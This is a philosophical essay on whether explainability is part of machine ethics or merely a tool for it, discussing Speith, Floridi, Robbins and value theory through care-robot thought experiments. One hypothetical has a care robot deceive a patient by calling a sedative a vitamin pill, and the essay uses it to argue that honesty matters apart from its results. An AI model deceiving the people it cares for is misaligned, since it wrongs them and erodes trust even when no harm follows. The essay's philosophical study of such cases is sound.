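# Whether explainability is a component of machine ethics or only a tool for it

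## Machine ethics and explainability

Machine ethics is research on how to build machines whose behaviour is morally acceptable. Philosophers contribute accounts of what acceptable behaviour is, and engineers look for ways to make robots and programs behave that way. Explainability research instead aims to make machines understandable, so that a doctor, a programmer or a rejected job applicant can find out why a system did what it did.

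Interest in explainability predates machine ethics. Researchers were already trying to explain the workings of rule-based expert systems in the 1970s, according to *Building Bridges for Better Machines* (Speith, 2023), a doctoral thesis in philosophy on how the two fields connect. Machine ethics took shape in the 2000s. Explainability drew wider attention only after the arrival of powerful machine learning programs, whose inner workings even specialists struggle to follow. Both fields now apply to the same machines, including care robots, self-driving vehicles and hiring systems.

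### Two senses of machine ethics

*Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (Cave, Nyrup and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two meanings of "ethical machine". The term can mean a machine that behaves as ethics requires, respecting and at best advancing the interests and values of those it affects, or a machine that can reason about ethics. In the broad sense, machine ethics is the project of building machines that behave acceptably, by whatever method works. In the narrow sense, it is the project of giving machines the ability to reason about ethics, as a means to acceptable behaviour.

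A machine can follow ethical constraints without doing any ethical reasoning. A cash machine, for example, should not defraud its users, and a well-designed one doesn't. It pays out only against a valid card and code, and only up to a limit. People judged those constraints appropriate before the machine went into service.

Cave and colleagues define reasoning broadly, as any processing of information that produces a solution to a problem, whether or not the processing is conscious. The reasoning is ethical if the problem is ethical, but they also want the problem to be hard for the machine, given the resources it has. A monitor might, for example, infer patients' blood sugar from video and offer insulin once the estimate reaches a fixed level. Its decisions have serious consequences and the inference is difficult, but the ethical part of its task consists of a single unambiguous rule. A healthcare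 robot described by the computer scientist Michael Anderson and his co-workers has a harder ethical task. Its duty to protect the patient's health conflicts with its duty to respect the patient's autonomy when the patient does not want the medicine, and it has to infer from examples a rule for when health should take priority.

The narrow project is worthwhile in cases like this one, where ethicists cannot state a principle that is both general and fully specific, and where the situations are too varied to list in advance. In other cases, ordinary safety engineering may be enough. A capacity for ethical reasoning also does not guarantee good conduct, in machines or in people. For example, a machine can reason flawlessly from the false premise that nobody is in the room.

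To test whether the healthcare robot had learned the right rule, Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson proposed asking ethicists whether they would have made the same choices. Winfield, Michael and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Ethics*, report a trial with a panel of five, in which agreement ranged from 75 to 100 per cent. The most contested question was whether a care worker should accept a patient's decision about treatment as final or try to change the patient's mind. Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz object that the test treats the machine as a black box, since the panel looks at its decisions but not at the reasoning behind them. This objection has more force for people who think a good decision made for a bad reason is morally defective than for those who care only about behaviour, though looking at the reasoning may help even the latter predict the machine's next decision.

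Speith takes the behavioural side, arguing that machine ethics should aim at "moral alignment", the degree to which a machine's behaviour is morally desirable from a human point of view. He thinks even a small gain counts, because companies and hospitals will deploy these machines anyway. He still expects much of the gain to come from giving machines some representation of moral considerations and a procedure that takes them into account. His favoured method is therefore narrower than his definition of the field, and it is easy to confuse the two.

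The role of explainability depends on whether machine ethics is about behaviour or ethical reasoning. If it is about behaviour, explanation is relevant only if it is part of behaving acceptably or helps to bring about acceptable behaviour. If it is about ethical reasoning, the question is whether a machine that weighs health against autonomy, but cannot tell anyone how it weighed them, has the full capacity for ethical reasoning or only part of it.

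An older classification, which the philosopher James Moor published in 2006, sorts the machines themselves. An implicit ethical agent is a machine whose construction keeps it away from unethical outcomes, such as an aircraft alarm that sounds when the ground comes too close. An explicit ethical agent picks out morally relevant information, processes it and reaches a decision on that basis, much as a chess program does with the position on the board. A full ethical agent can make moral judgements and justify them, and it has the consciousness, intentionality and free will that so far only human beings possess. (Moor also had a bottom rung, for anything whose use has moral effects. Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Moral Agents*, gives the example of a digital watch that reminds its owner of appointments.)

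In Winfield and colleagues' summary of Moor's classification, the ability to justify a judgement appears only in the highest category, the full ethical agent. Cave and colleagues describe the full agent only as comparable to a human moral decision-maker in most relevant respects. Misselhorn reports that Moor thought explicit agents were the sensible target for research. Giving reasons may still be within what machine ethics is trying to build, because a machine may be able to report the considerations behind a decision without consciousness or free will. Moor's classification has no separate category for such a machine.

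Machine ethics is the smaller part of the ethics of AI. According to Winfield and colleagues, most work in the field concerns how developers, manufacturers and operators should behave so that their systems do little harm. Whether a hospital should leave dying patients in a robot's care is a question about human conduct, while what the robot should do when two patients call at once is a question for machine ethics. The terms are not settled. Misselhorn, for example, uses "machine ethics" for the philosophical study of moral machines and "artificial morality" for the attempt to build them. Explainability comes up in both parts of the field. A rule requiring manufacturers to disclose how their products work seems to concern human conduct, whereas a robot's ability to state why it left a room looks more like machine ethics.

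### What an explanation depends on

A system is explainable if it enables particular people to understand particular aspects of it. Calling a system explainable therefore conveys little unless one also specifies what the explanation is about, who gives it, who receives it and what it is for.

Speith uses the example of an autonomous vehicle that crashes into a wall to show that explanations can differ in what they explain and whom they suit. Hardware experts use the laws of optics to work out whether the laser sensor could have detected the wall. Software experts check whether the collision-avoidance routines were working. The insurance agent, who can follow neither investigation, relies on a report that the car misclassified the wall as heavy rain and kept driving towards its destination. These accounts can be compatible because they concern different aspects of the same event. For Speith,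 a set of statements counts as an explanation only if it has increased somebody's understanding. A picture marking the pixels an image classifier relied on may increase a specialist's understanding but not a layperson's.

The explanation can come from the machine itself or from people who analyse it from outside. Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, built a system that generates explanations of the ethics of a robot's plan. Their example comes from the film *Robot & Frank*, in which an ageing jewel thief discovers that his domestic robot does not distinguish legal acts from criminal ones, and enlists it for a burglary. In their version, Frank has doubts about the plan and questions the robot. His questions can be contrastive, asking why the plan contains one thing rather than another. In a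 user study, the generated explanations helped people understand the ethical principles underlying a plan, though people who understand a robot's principles may still find them appalling.

Some machines are harder to explain than others. If a program reaches its decisions by applying stated moral principles, those principles can also serve as its explanation, which is partly why Speith recommends building moral machines this way. An artificial neural network, which learns from examples by adjusting many numerical connections, has no stated principles that could serve this purpose. Someone must first find a human concept that fits what a cluster of its units is doing, such as responding to curves in a picture, and then put the finding in terms the intended reader can use. Many researchers call the first step interpretability and the second explainability, but others reverse the terms or treat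 them as synonyms.

People usually want to understand a machine so that they can repair it, know whom to blame for an accident, or be sure that it treats applicants fairly. Speith divides each of these aims in two. An applicant, for example, wants the hiring system to be fair and also wants to be able to tell whether it is. An explanation can directly show whether the system is fair, but it makes the system fairer only if somebody acts on it. Speith therefore treats understanding in most cases as an intermediate step towards something else, which seems to make explainability a tool.

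### The robot in the intensive-care unit

Speith invented a case that brings machine ethics and explainability together. A medical care robot in an intensive-care unit does not help a dying patient, although it is able to. Onlookers who know that the robot has a capacity for moral reasoning wonder what it is doing and become less confident in that capacity. If the robot can explain itself, it can tell them that it recognized the patient's condition as critical but estimated that its battery would not last long enough for it to help, so it turned round and called the doctor.

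Speith comments that people who hear this explanation and find it sensible should accept the robot more readily and stop doubting its moral capacities. The explanation would also help them tell proper behaviour from a malfunction. But the robot treats the patient in exactly the same way whether or not it explains itself afterwards. The explanation changes only what the onlookers know, and perhaps their attitude towards the robot.

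The battery also appears in an earlier, more formal example. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (Baum, Hermanns and Speith, 2019) describes a hospital robot that looks after up to three patients in separate rooms and uses a unit of energy for every unit of distance it travels along the hallways. It can recharge at a station, but once it starts it cannot stop until the battery is full. Any patient may call at any time. Each request has a priority, but the robot does not receive it, so it has to work from probabilities about what the patient needs. The charge level therefore matters morally, because a robot that uses its energy to bring someone a glass of water may be stuck at the station when a patient stops breathing.

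There are two ways to explain why the robot in intensive care left the room. A causal explanation would say that the charge sensor returned a low value, the planning software calculated from this that the treatment would probably break off halfway, and the software selected a different action. An explanation that gives reasons would show why leaving made sense given what the robot was trying to achieve. Misselhorn sets out the standard philosophical theory of such reasons, which goes back to David Hume. A reason for acting combines a belief with a "pro-attitude", which is a desire or some other state that favours bringing something about. In her example, a person's reason for going to the library is a desire to read *Anna Karenina* and a belief that the library has a copy. In the robot's case, the pro-attitude would be towards the patient's survival, and the belief would be that a doctor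 could complete the treatment when the robot's battery was too low for it to do so.

Philosophers disagree about whether a robot has beliefs and desires. On the view that Misselhorn associates with Daniel Dennett, it is enough that ascribing them helps people explain and predict what the robot does. Philosophers who require real inner states will say that the robot's statement is a causal explanation phrased in terms of beliefs and desires. The statement can be useful to a nurse on either view, but the dispute matters for whether the robot can give reasons in the way people give them to each other.

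A motivating reason is the consideration an agent acted on, while a justifying reason is one that counts in favour of the act, whether or not the agent acted on it. In Speith's story the low battery is both. But suppose the robot's program sends it out of the room at every change of shift, and its battery happened to be low at the time. The low charge would still count in favour of fetching a doctor, but it would not be why the robot left. Or suppose the gauge was faulty and the battery was full. Then the robot's account of why it left would be accurate, even though it could have stayed and helped the patient. Someone deciding whether to keep the robot on the ward most needs to know its motivating reasons, because it will act on them again, whereas a relative who asks whether leaving was right is asking for a justification.

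Speith (2024), in *Unlocking the Potential of Machine Ethics with Explainability*, calls explainability a powerful tool for machine ethics and allows that it can also count as part of machine ethics. If it is a part, then a machine like the care robot is incomplete as a piece of machine ethics when nobody can learn its reasons, however well it treats its patients. If it is only a tool, then explanations matter only for their effects, such as warranted trust and quicker repairs, and anything else with the same effects could replace them.

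## Component and tool

A component is something without which a whole would be incomplete, even if something else produced the same useful effects. A component can still be useful, as a keel is part of a ship and also steadies it. Therefore, even if explanations are extremely useful, that does not show that they are only tools, with no importance beyond their effects.

The question is still ambiguous, because "machine ethics" can refer to a field of research, to what makes a machine ethical, or to what morality requires.

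### Part of what?

Cave and colleagues reserve the name "machine ethics" for research that contributes directly to creating ethical machines, whether by engineers who build them or theorists who help those engineers. They call philosophical work on the technology's wider implications "machine metaethics" and place their own paper there. By this standard, explainability is a topic in machine ethics if research on it directly helps people build ethical machines. But research in a field can include work on its tools. Astronomers, for example, design telescopes and hold conferences about them, although telescopes are not what they study. Explainability could therefore be a topic in machine ethics simply because it is a good tool.

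Someone who calls explainability a component may instead mean that it is part of what makes a machine ethical. Not every physical part is a component in this sense. The care robot needs its battery to help anyone, but nobody would say the battery is part of what makes it ethical. It also matters where the explanation comes from. Speith thinks that machines will become more moral if engineers either enable them to explain themselves or develop ways to explain them from outside. The ability to explain itself belongs to the robot, unlike a program that engineers run on its records at the manufacturer's office. The robot may still have the property of being open to such analysis.

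Explanation could also be part of what morality requires of a machine, or of the people who make and use it. Speith (2024) counts explainability as part of machine ethics because giving explanations can be an ethical requirement. This leaves open who has to meet the requirement.

Brand and Nannini (2023), in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, argue that only people can have moral duties. On their view, a moral duty holds between parties who could imagine changing places. A small-business owner who demands that a bank judge her loan application on merit must accept that she would owe applicants the same if she worked at the bank. A machine cannot change places with her, they argue, because it does not share human vulnerability or justify its actions by moral norms as people do. The machine therefore has no duties, but the bank's employee does. An employee who approves whatever an opaque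 program recommends can give no reason except that the program recommended it. Brand and Nannini conclude that explainable AI belongs among people's moral duties, and they credit the tools that generate explanations with "instrumental moral value". These claims are consistent because the duty is the employee's and the tools help the employee fulfil it.

The answers can differ even for a single robot. Suppose the care robot in the intensive-care unit leaves the dying patient's bedside and cannot explain its actions. The family complain, the manufacturer's engineers work out from the robot's records that it left because its battery was low, and the hospital tells the family. If the engineers' method also helps people build better robots, the researchers who developed it were doing machine ethics. The hospital may have owed the family an explanation, in which case morality required one. But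 the engineers' explanation did not change how the robot had behaved at the bedside, so it is hard to count it as part of what made the robot ethical. Someone who thinks that a good carer answers a family's questions will still say that the robot itself fell short because it could not answer, however well it treated the patient.

### Necessary things that are not parts

In the abstract of his thesis, Speith writes that machine ethics "requires" explainability and that explainability "includes" machine ethics. Requiring something is different from containing it. Arson requires oxygen, because fire does, but a lawyer's theory of arson would discuss intent, property and danger to life, not oxygen.

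"Includes" does suggest that machine ethics is part of explainability, but later in the thesis Speith calls explainability "an integral part" of machine ethics. Two different things cannot each be literally part of the other. He more plausibly means that the two fields support each other. His 2024 paper suggests, for example, that a machine's moral constraints could form the basis of its explanations, and that machine ethics needs explainability to reach its full potential. This need is weaker than a fire's need for oxygen, since a field can achieve a good deal without reaching its full potential.

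Often a thing is necessary only because nobody has found an alternative. Suppose engineers can find defects in a robot's moral rules only by getting explanations of its decisions. Anyone who wants to build ethical robots then needs explanations. If somebody later invents a way to repair such defects without anyone having to understand them, that need disappears. A component of machine ethics would not lose its place this way, because that place does not depend on the lack of an alternative.

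### Instrumental, final and constitutive value

Value theory, the branch of philosophy that studies what is good and in what way, has more exact terms for these differences. Someone might say that helping people in need is good because it is good for their needs to be met, and that this is good because meeting them brings pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) uses this chain of answers to argue that a justification must eventually stop at something good for its own sake, which is said to have final value. Helping has instrumental value if it is good as a means to something else.

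Korsgaard (1983), in *Two Distinctions in Goodness*, argued that philosophers often confuse this distinction with another, about where a thing's value comes from. A thing's value is intrinsic if it depends on what the thing is like in itself, and extrinsic if it depends on the thing's relations to other things. According to *A Distinction in Value* (1999), the traditional view was that valuing something for its own sake is the same as valuing it for its internal properties. Korsgaard's counterexample is a gorgeously enamelled frying pan, which she thinks can be good for its own sake because of its role in people's lives. Shelly Kagan suggests the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. The pen's value would come from its history, and a physically identical pen would lack it.

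Korsgaard thinks one result of the confusion is that philosophers treat anything whose goodness depends on its being pleasant as a mere means to pleasure. A similar mistake is easy to make about explanations. An explanation that nobody hears or understands seems worth little, so its value depends on its relation to a listener. It does not follow that the explanation is only a means to some further effect on the listener.

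Korsgaard also allows that people may value luxurious instruments for their own sake, on condition that the instruments are useful. If she is right, a thing can even have final value because it is useful. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the philosopher W. D. Ross thought that only facts could be good for their own sake, so he would have placed the value in the fact that the pan plays this role. A follower of Ross could likewise say that the fact that the family understand what happened is good for its own sake, and that the hospital's statement has value only through its relation to that fact.

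A part can also have constitutive value, which means that it is good because it is part of what a good thing consists in. Listening to a friend's troubles, for example, is part of what being friends consists in, whereas a train ticket to the friend's town is a means to keeping up the friendship. The encyclopedia article warns against treating instrumental value as the only kind of value that a thing can get from something else. A medical test result may be good because it indicates that the patient is healthy, although it does nothing to make the patient healthy. The relation of part to whole may be another exception. A blog post, *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009), adds a related question to Korsgaard's scheme, which is whether a thing with final value is itself of ultimate concern or contributes its value to something larger.

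Being a component is closest to having constitutive value, and it does not require final value. The philosopher G. E. Moore argued that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. In his example, the consciousness of a beautiful object has great value, although the consciousness and the object have little value separately. Similarly, an explanation might be worth little by itself and still be an important part of treating a family decently. Final value isn't enough to make something a component either. The hospital's staff might value the robot's elegant casing for its own sake, but the casing is not part of machine ethics. Philosophers could therefore agree on whether explanation has value in itself and still disagree about whether it is a component.

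### The replacement test

The encyclopedia article observes that if something is good only as a means to an end, people lose nothing of value by reaching that end by a shorter route. For example, a cable car is enough for someone who only wants to see the view from a summit, but not for someone who wants to climb the mountain, because the ascent is part of the climb.

The replacement test applies this idea to explanation. The test is original to this report and has no standing in the literature. Suppose that all the effects of explanations came about in some other way and nothing else changed. If anything that belongs to machine ethics would still be missing, explanation is a component of machine ethics. Otherwise, it is only a tool.

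In a related thought experiment, Moore tested whether a thing is intrinsically good by imagining it in absolute isolation and considering whether its existence would still be good. This would be misleading here, because a part that is worthless in isolation can still be important in its place. The replacement test instead removes the explanation and leaves everything around it unchanged.

The result depends on what counts as an effect. If the effects of an explanation include the family having received one, nothing else could produce them, and explanation is trivially a component. Understanding is a harder case, because on Speith's definition any other statement that made the family understand why the robot left might be a different explanation. It is safer to count only what follows from understanding, such as repairs, well-placed trust and accurate judgements about who was to blame.

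Reliable sensors are easy to classify as a tool. Cave and colleagues describe an automated factory where the only moral concern is that every machine stops when a person enters the production floor. Recognizing people may be technically difficult, but once the system can do it, no significant ethical problem remains. If the owners replaced the system's cameras with a gate that cuts the power whenever someone opens it, the workers would be as safe as before, and nothing that belongs to machine ethics would be missing. The cameras are therefore a tool, even though the factory would be deadly without them or some substitute.

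Event logs, which record what a system detected and did, also seem to be tools. Speith notes that after an accident, investigators can sometimes reconstruct how a system reached its decision, and so find out whether its implementation or its moral capacities caused the failure. A log makes this easier, but investigators would not need one if they could learn just as much by running a copy of the system through the same situation.

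Honesty is different because it may be a component of acceptable behaviour as well as a useful means to it. Suppose a care robot tells a patient that a sedative is a vitamin pill. He takes it, sleeps well and never learns the truth. Apart from his false belief about the pill, everything goes as it would have if the robot had been honest, including his trust in the robot. Most people would probably still say that the robot treated him wrongly. If they are right, honesty matters apart from its usefulness. A strict consequentialist, who judges conduct only by its results, might reply that the robot did nothing wrong.

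Keeping promises gives a similar result. A robot tells a patient it will come back at six to keep her company, but it does not. A nurse happens to drop in then instead, and the patient enjoys the evening just as much. She can still complain that somebody broke a promise to her. On Brand and Nannini's account, the robot cannot have broken it, since promises create duties and machines have none. Keeping the promise would then be part of what morality requires of the hospital, and the robot would be the hospital's means of keeping it.

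Explanation itself is harder to judge. Cave and colleagues compare two medical systems, one of which only recommends patients for a specific cancer treatment. If it reduces death and illness from both untreated tumours and unnecessary treatment, people arguably have good reason to trust it even if it cannot explain itself. In this case, good results can replace explanation as a reason for trust. The other system manages every treatment decision in a hospital, including which groups of patients should have priority. Such decisions are ethically contentious and there is no clear outcome to measure them by, so people's trust has to rest partly on the system's reasons.

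Explanation has a substitute in the cancer clinic but not in the hospital. This difference shows only that explanation is necessary in the hospital, not that it is a component of machine ethics there. To apply the test, one has to imagine a substitute, such as an infallible panel that certifies the hospital's priorities as right. Patients would then know that the decision was right, but they might still lack something, because they would have no reasons to challenge. Cave and colleagues regard morality as a social system as well as a set of standards for individual decisions, and within this system people ask for each other's reasons, challenge them and sometimes demand apologies. Whether one finds anything missing therefore depends on whether one thinks this exchange is part of morality or cares only about getting the priorities right.

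### Limits of the test

The test depends on a prior view of what machine ethics is for, and even ethical reasoning can count as a tool. Suppose the healthcare robot used an enormous table of situations and responses to act exactly as it would have by weighing health against autonomy. The robot would lack nothing if machine ethics is about behaviour, but it would lack what the project set out to build if machine ethics is about giving machines a capacity for ethical reasoning. Even in that narrow project, the reasoning is a means to acceptable behaviour, so it is still a tool by the standard of the broad project.

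The test is also stricter than the everyday notion of a part. A keel would fail it, because a flat-bottomed barge can be a complete vessel without one. People's judgements about the imagined cases may also be unreliable. People find it hard to imagine a lie with no bad effects without half expecting the patient to find out, and some of their disapproval may come from that expectation.

The test helps least in deciding whether explainability is a topic in the research field, because the boundaries of fields are partly conventional. Cave and colleagues exclude machine metaethics by stipulation, and other researchers could reasonably include it. If the organizers of a machine ethics conference add a session on explanation, they help make explainability a topic in the field. Their decision does not affect whether a robot is less ethical because it cannot give its reasons, or whether a hospital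 owes those reasons to a patient's family.

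## The two main arguments

The claim that explainability is a component of machine ethics comes mainly from Speith, who reached it over several years and gave two reasons for it. More people defend the view that explainability is only a tool, but most of them were addressing a slightly different question, such as whether every AI system should have to explain itself.

### From supplement to integral part

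In *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, a 2018 workshop paper, Baum, Hermanns and Speith call explainability a "supplement" to machine ethics. Unlike some researchers, they think suitable moral constraints are not enough for people to reasonably trust a machine, at least if it has to act on incomplete information. They argue that even if future machines behaved as well as is logically possible, people who could not understand the machines' reasons would still lack justified trust in them. Nobody could then recommend the machines in good conscience for work such as advising judges or politicians, because in a liberal democracy such advice has to be open to scrutiny.

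This thought experiment is close to the replacement test, since it removes explanation and leaves the machines' behaviour perfect. Justified trust is lost. But the authors define machine ethics as the search for constraints that make machines behave acceptably, and in the imagined case that search has already succeeded. On their definition, justified trust is additional to machine ethics, so "supplement" is the right word for whatever provides it.

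Explanation may not be the only way to secure trust. In one of their examples, a care robot has enough power to resuscitate a patient but not to return to its charging station afterwards. If other patients will probably need resuscitating later, a calculation of expected benefits can favour leaving to recharge. In their view, designers should rule this out, above all because people who saw the robot turn away from a dying patient would not trust it. In a later example from Speith, a robot in intensive care also turns away, but its battery is too low for it to help. It keeps the onlookers' trust by telling them why. Designers can therefore protect trust either by changing what a robot does or by having it explain its actions, so explanation looks like a tool as far as trust is concerned.

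In his thesis, Speith goes further. He argues that explainability reduces the risks of machine ethics, strengthens the reasons for pursuing it and brings some new advantages. The last of these advantages, which takes up a single paragraph, is that explainability can count as part of machine ethics itself. His argument is roughly this:

1. Attributing responsibility and upholding human agency are genuine moral concerns.
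2. Explainability serves these concerns.
3. Therefore, explainability is an integral part of machine ethics.

### The missing premise

The first premise is hard to dispute, but the second is partly a matter of fact. Speith supports it by describing people who have to act on the output of a system they do not understand. They cannot competently accept or reject its advice, so they merely carry it out, and it seems unfair to hold them responsible for the result. If the system explains its recommendation, they can compare the explanation with their own view and decide for themselves.

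Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. It would follow if everything that serves a genuine moral concern were part of machine ethics, but Speith does not state this premise, and it is far too broad. Event logs serve the attribution of responsibility, because investigators use them to find out who was at fault in an accident. Working sensors serve a moral concern even more clearly. Speith himself points out that a machine can do harm because a sensor has failed, and that improving its moral capacities would then be useless. One of his remedies is a safety mode for when sensor readings stray from set standards. Regularly cleaning a robot's camera helps prevent the same harm, so the missing premise would make that cleaning part of machine ethics.

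Logs serve responsibility indirectly, by helping people to explain what happened, but explanations also serve it indirectly. A defender therefore couldn't exclude logs alone by replying that only direct help counts. In Speith's examples, an explanation that reveals a programming mistake identifies the developer as potentially responsible, and one that reveals a flaw in the machine's moral capacities identifies the ethicist who designed them, but somebody still has to judge whether that person deserves the blame. Dusting the camera meets the standard of direct help better than explanation does, because it prevents harm without anybody having to draw conclusions from it.

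Speith contrasts an integral part with a merely convenient addition, so by "integral" he may mean only that machine ethics needs explainability. That reading would make his argument much easier to defend, but people who regard explainability as an indispensable tool could then accept its conclusion.

It is also unclear whether responsibility and human agency are concerns of machine ethics in particular. The thesis first mentions both when discussing the risks of machine ethics. Machines with moral capacities might make it harder to tell who is responsible for an accident, and people who rely on them might lose their skill in making moral decisions. Work that limits a side effect is not necessarily part of the activity that causes it. A dye factory needs a filter to keep its waste out of the river, and running the factory responsibly includes fitting one, but the filter plays no part in making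 dye. If machine ethics is only about how machines behave, explainability could similarly be a safeguard that machine ethics needs but does not include.

Another passage in the thesis is hard to reconcile with the claim that explainability is a component of machine ethics. Responding to the worry that autonomous vehicles will kill some people who would otherwise have lived, Speith compares them to seat belts, which have arguably killed a few people and saved many more. He says that all that counts in the end is whether the world is a better place overall. Taken literally, this would mean that explainability, like everything else, matters only for its effects. He probably didn't mean it so strictly, but the remark shows how easily a behavioural view of machine ethics turns into the view that only results matter.

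In his 2024 paper, Speith still lists responsibility and agency among the things that explainability protects, but he no longer uses them to argue that it is part of machine ethics. He now argues that giving explanations can be an ethical requirement, citing the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh. This is a better argument, because it does not also make the technician's dusting of a robot's camera part of machine ethics. Patients may have a right to a robot that doesn't run into them, but they have no right to the dusting itself, since a camera that never gathered dust would suit them just as well. If they have a right to an explanation, only an explanation will satisfy it.

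### Possible repairs

There are at least three ways to replace the missing premise with something more plausible.

One argument uses the broad definition of machine ethics, which concerns behaviour. Answering questions is part of a machine's behaviour, so if behaving acceptably includes explaining its actions to people who ask, a machine that cannot do so behaves less acceptably than one that can. Cave and colleagues come close to this argument. They say that a machine can become better aligned by making better individual decisions or by fitting better into morality as a social system, and they give a machine that can explain its reasons as an example of the second. The argument does not cover event logs, because nobody thinks a machine behaves badly merely by keeping no records.

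This repair covers less than Speith wants, because he counts explanations that people obtain by analysing a machine from outside, and these are not part of the machine's behaviour. The repair also assumes that acceptable behaviour includes giving answers, but a cash machine that pays out correctly behaves acceptably without giving any.

Explainability might also belong to machine ethics because giving reasons is part of being a moral agent. A person can be a good moral agent without keeping a diary, but she seems to lack something if she can never say why she did anything. If that is right, explanations are part of machine ethics and logs are not. However, Speith cannot easily use this argument. Critics of machine ethics object that machines cannot be moral agents because they lack free will and consciousness, and he answers that this does not matter as long as their behaviour becomes more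 desirable. He can no longer set moral agency aside if he argues that explainability belongs to machine ethics because it belongs to moral agency.

The remaining way to repair the argument is to appeal to a duty to explain, as his 2024 paper does. The weakness of this approach is that the duty may fall on people, as Brand and Nannini argue. A robot's explainability could then still be a tool for fulfilling their duty.

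### Explanation as an enabling condition

Defenders of the tool view can grant that explanations are morally important but say that their importance comes from other principles. Turilli and Floridi (2009) take this kind of position on organizations that disclose information in *The ethics of information transparency*. They argue that transparency is not an ethical principle in itself, because disclosure can be ethically neutral, as when an operating system announces new e-mail. Transparency becomes ethically relevant only when the disclosed information affects a principle such as safety or privacy. They then call it a "pro-ethical condition", which can help or hinder people in following that principle.

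Turilli and Floridi describe two ways in which ethical principles relate to information. Some principles, including accountability, safety, welfare and informed consent, depend on information. Others, such as privacy, anonymity and copyright, restrict who may have it or how they may use it. Disclosing false, partial or excessive information can damage either kind of principle. For example, the accounts that Enron disclosed before its collapse made the company less accountable because they misled readers. Turilli and Floridi conclude that organizations have to decide case by case what to disclose, and that they should also disclose how they produced the information, since readers cannot otherwise tell whether it is fair and accurate.

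The argument from neutrality is weaker than it looks. Telling a stranger the correct time is also ethically unremarkable, but honesty can still be a moral principle. A program that announces new e-mail also isn't accounting for anything it has done. Explaining a decision to the person it harmed is much narrower than disclosing information in general, and it might be morally required even though most disclosure is not.

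Turilli and Floridi's list of principles that depend on information also mixes principles that information helps to achieve with principles that include it. In 2001 Ford recalled 13 million Firestone tyres that were liable to blow out, and they use the case to show that safety may depend on telling the public. But the drivers would have been just as safe if Ford had been able to replace every tyre during routine services without saying why. Informed consent, by contrast, includes the information. If a surgeon doesn't mention the risks of an operation to a patient who would have agreed to it anyway, and the operation goes well, the patient is no worse off, but she did not give informed consent. Information can therefore enable a principle by being part of it. Turilli and Floridi show that explanation often serves other principles, but not that it is never part of them.

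Ten years later, Floridi did call something similar a principle. Floridi and Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, compared six prominent statements of principles for AI, containing 47 principles in total. Most fitted under the four principles common in medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and being just. They added a fifth, "explicability", because all six documents referred in some way to understanding AI systems and holding them to account.

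Floridi and Cowls say that explicability "complements" the other four principles, and in a heading they describe it as "enabling" them. To make AI beneficial, people have to understand what good or harm it is doing. They have to know how a machine would act in their place to decide sensibly whether to hand a decision over to it. If something goes badly wrong, justice requires them to know whom to hold accountable, so they have to understand why it happened.

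If this is all that explicability does, it is a tool, even though it appears on a list of principles. A hospital can likewise have a rule that staff must wash their hands, solely to prevent infection. The list may not even need a fifth principle, since the other four already require people to do whatever is necessary to fulfil them. But Floridi and Cowls define explicability to include both intelligibility (how a system works) and accountability (who is responsible for the way it works). The tool view is plausible for intelligibility but less so for accountability, because many people want those responsible for a wrong to answer for it even when this will prevent nothing. The agreement among the six documents does not help decide the matter, since they could all endorse explicability for different reasons.

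### Robbins's objections

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues against a principle requiring AI to be explicable. He grants that explanations can be useful. For example, a chess player could learn from a program's explanation of its moves. But he objects to making explanations a moral requirement. He thinks the purpose of that requirement is to keep people in control, since someone who knows which considerations led to a decision can accept, disregard, challenge or overrule it.

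Robbins therefore argues that the explanation should go to the person who uses the system, not the person it makes a decision about. An applicant who learns that a bank's program refused her a loan because of her debt-to-income ratio usually cannot tell whether the ratio justified the refusal, but a loan officer can. Robbins accepts that the applicant should sometimes get an explanation for other ethical reasons, such as enabling her to contest a mistake. In his view, though, an explanation is a tool because it mainly serves to give the user control.

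Robbins then objects that the principle applies to machines in general, when the need for an explanation comes from the particular decision and the harm it may do. He demands an explanation when his daughter hits her brother, but he doesn't mind if she suddenly starts to dance and cannot say why. He thinks it would be silly to require children to be explicable in general, and the same goes for machines. If a bank's program flags a card payment as suspicious, the customer can confirm that she made it, so Robbins sees no reason for the program to give an explanation.

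He also describes a program that checks emergency calls for voice patterns associated with cardiac arrest. It detected cardiac arrest with 93 per cent accuracy, compared with 73 per cent for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster on average. A strict requirement of explicability would forbid its use. Robbins says that the program cannot cause harm, because a patient whose cardiac arrest it misses is no worse off than without it. But it could cause harm if operators came to assume that there is no emergency unless the program reports one, a difficulty he mentions in a footnote. Still, he is surely right that some useful programs carry little risk and don't need to be explainable.

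None of this shows that explanation is only a tool. Robbins thinks that anyone who cannot explain a decision that could cause harm is doing wrong, however they reached it. That is a moral requirement to explain, though it applies only to some decisions. Keeping promises can likewise be part of morality even though a person who has made no promises has none to keep. His objection refutes the claim that every ethical machine must be explainable, but a defender of the component view can say that explainability is part of machine ethics wherever a machine makes decisions that could cause harm.

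Robbins has a further argument about those decisions, the "catch" of his title. Suppose a machine learning program decides on loans and explains each decision. The explanation gives the loan officer control only if she can tell whether the program's considerations were acceptable. To do that, she must already know which considerations are acceptable, such as a low ratio of debt to savings, and which are not, such as the applicant's height. But if people know this, they can write the acceptable considerations into an ordinary program, whose rules are open to inspection from the start, and they no longer need machine learning. Robbins concludes that explainable machine learning is either useless for control or unnecessary.

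*Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman, 2023) rejects the inference that people who can judge reasons can also write rules for them. People can tell whether somebody has recognized a cat, and whether they did so on the right basis, but have never managed to write down rules that pick out all and only cats. They can also tell good driving from bad without being able to fully describe how they drive. Engineers turned to machine learning because such rules are hard to formulate.

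The loan example has the same problem. An officer may know that income and debt are relevant and height is not, but she may not know how much weight to give income and debt in every combination. Robbins suggests that if a program finds a consideration nobody had thought of, such as an eye colour that indicates a disease, researchers should test it and then add it to an ordinary program. This works for a single clear indicator but not when the difficulty is in weighing several considerations, as it often is in moral decisions. Anderson's healthcare robot learned from examples for this reason. Ethicists could judge its explanations as they judged its decisions, without having a complete rule, so the catch does not make explanation pointless there.

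### Wicked machines

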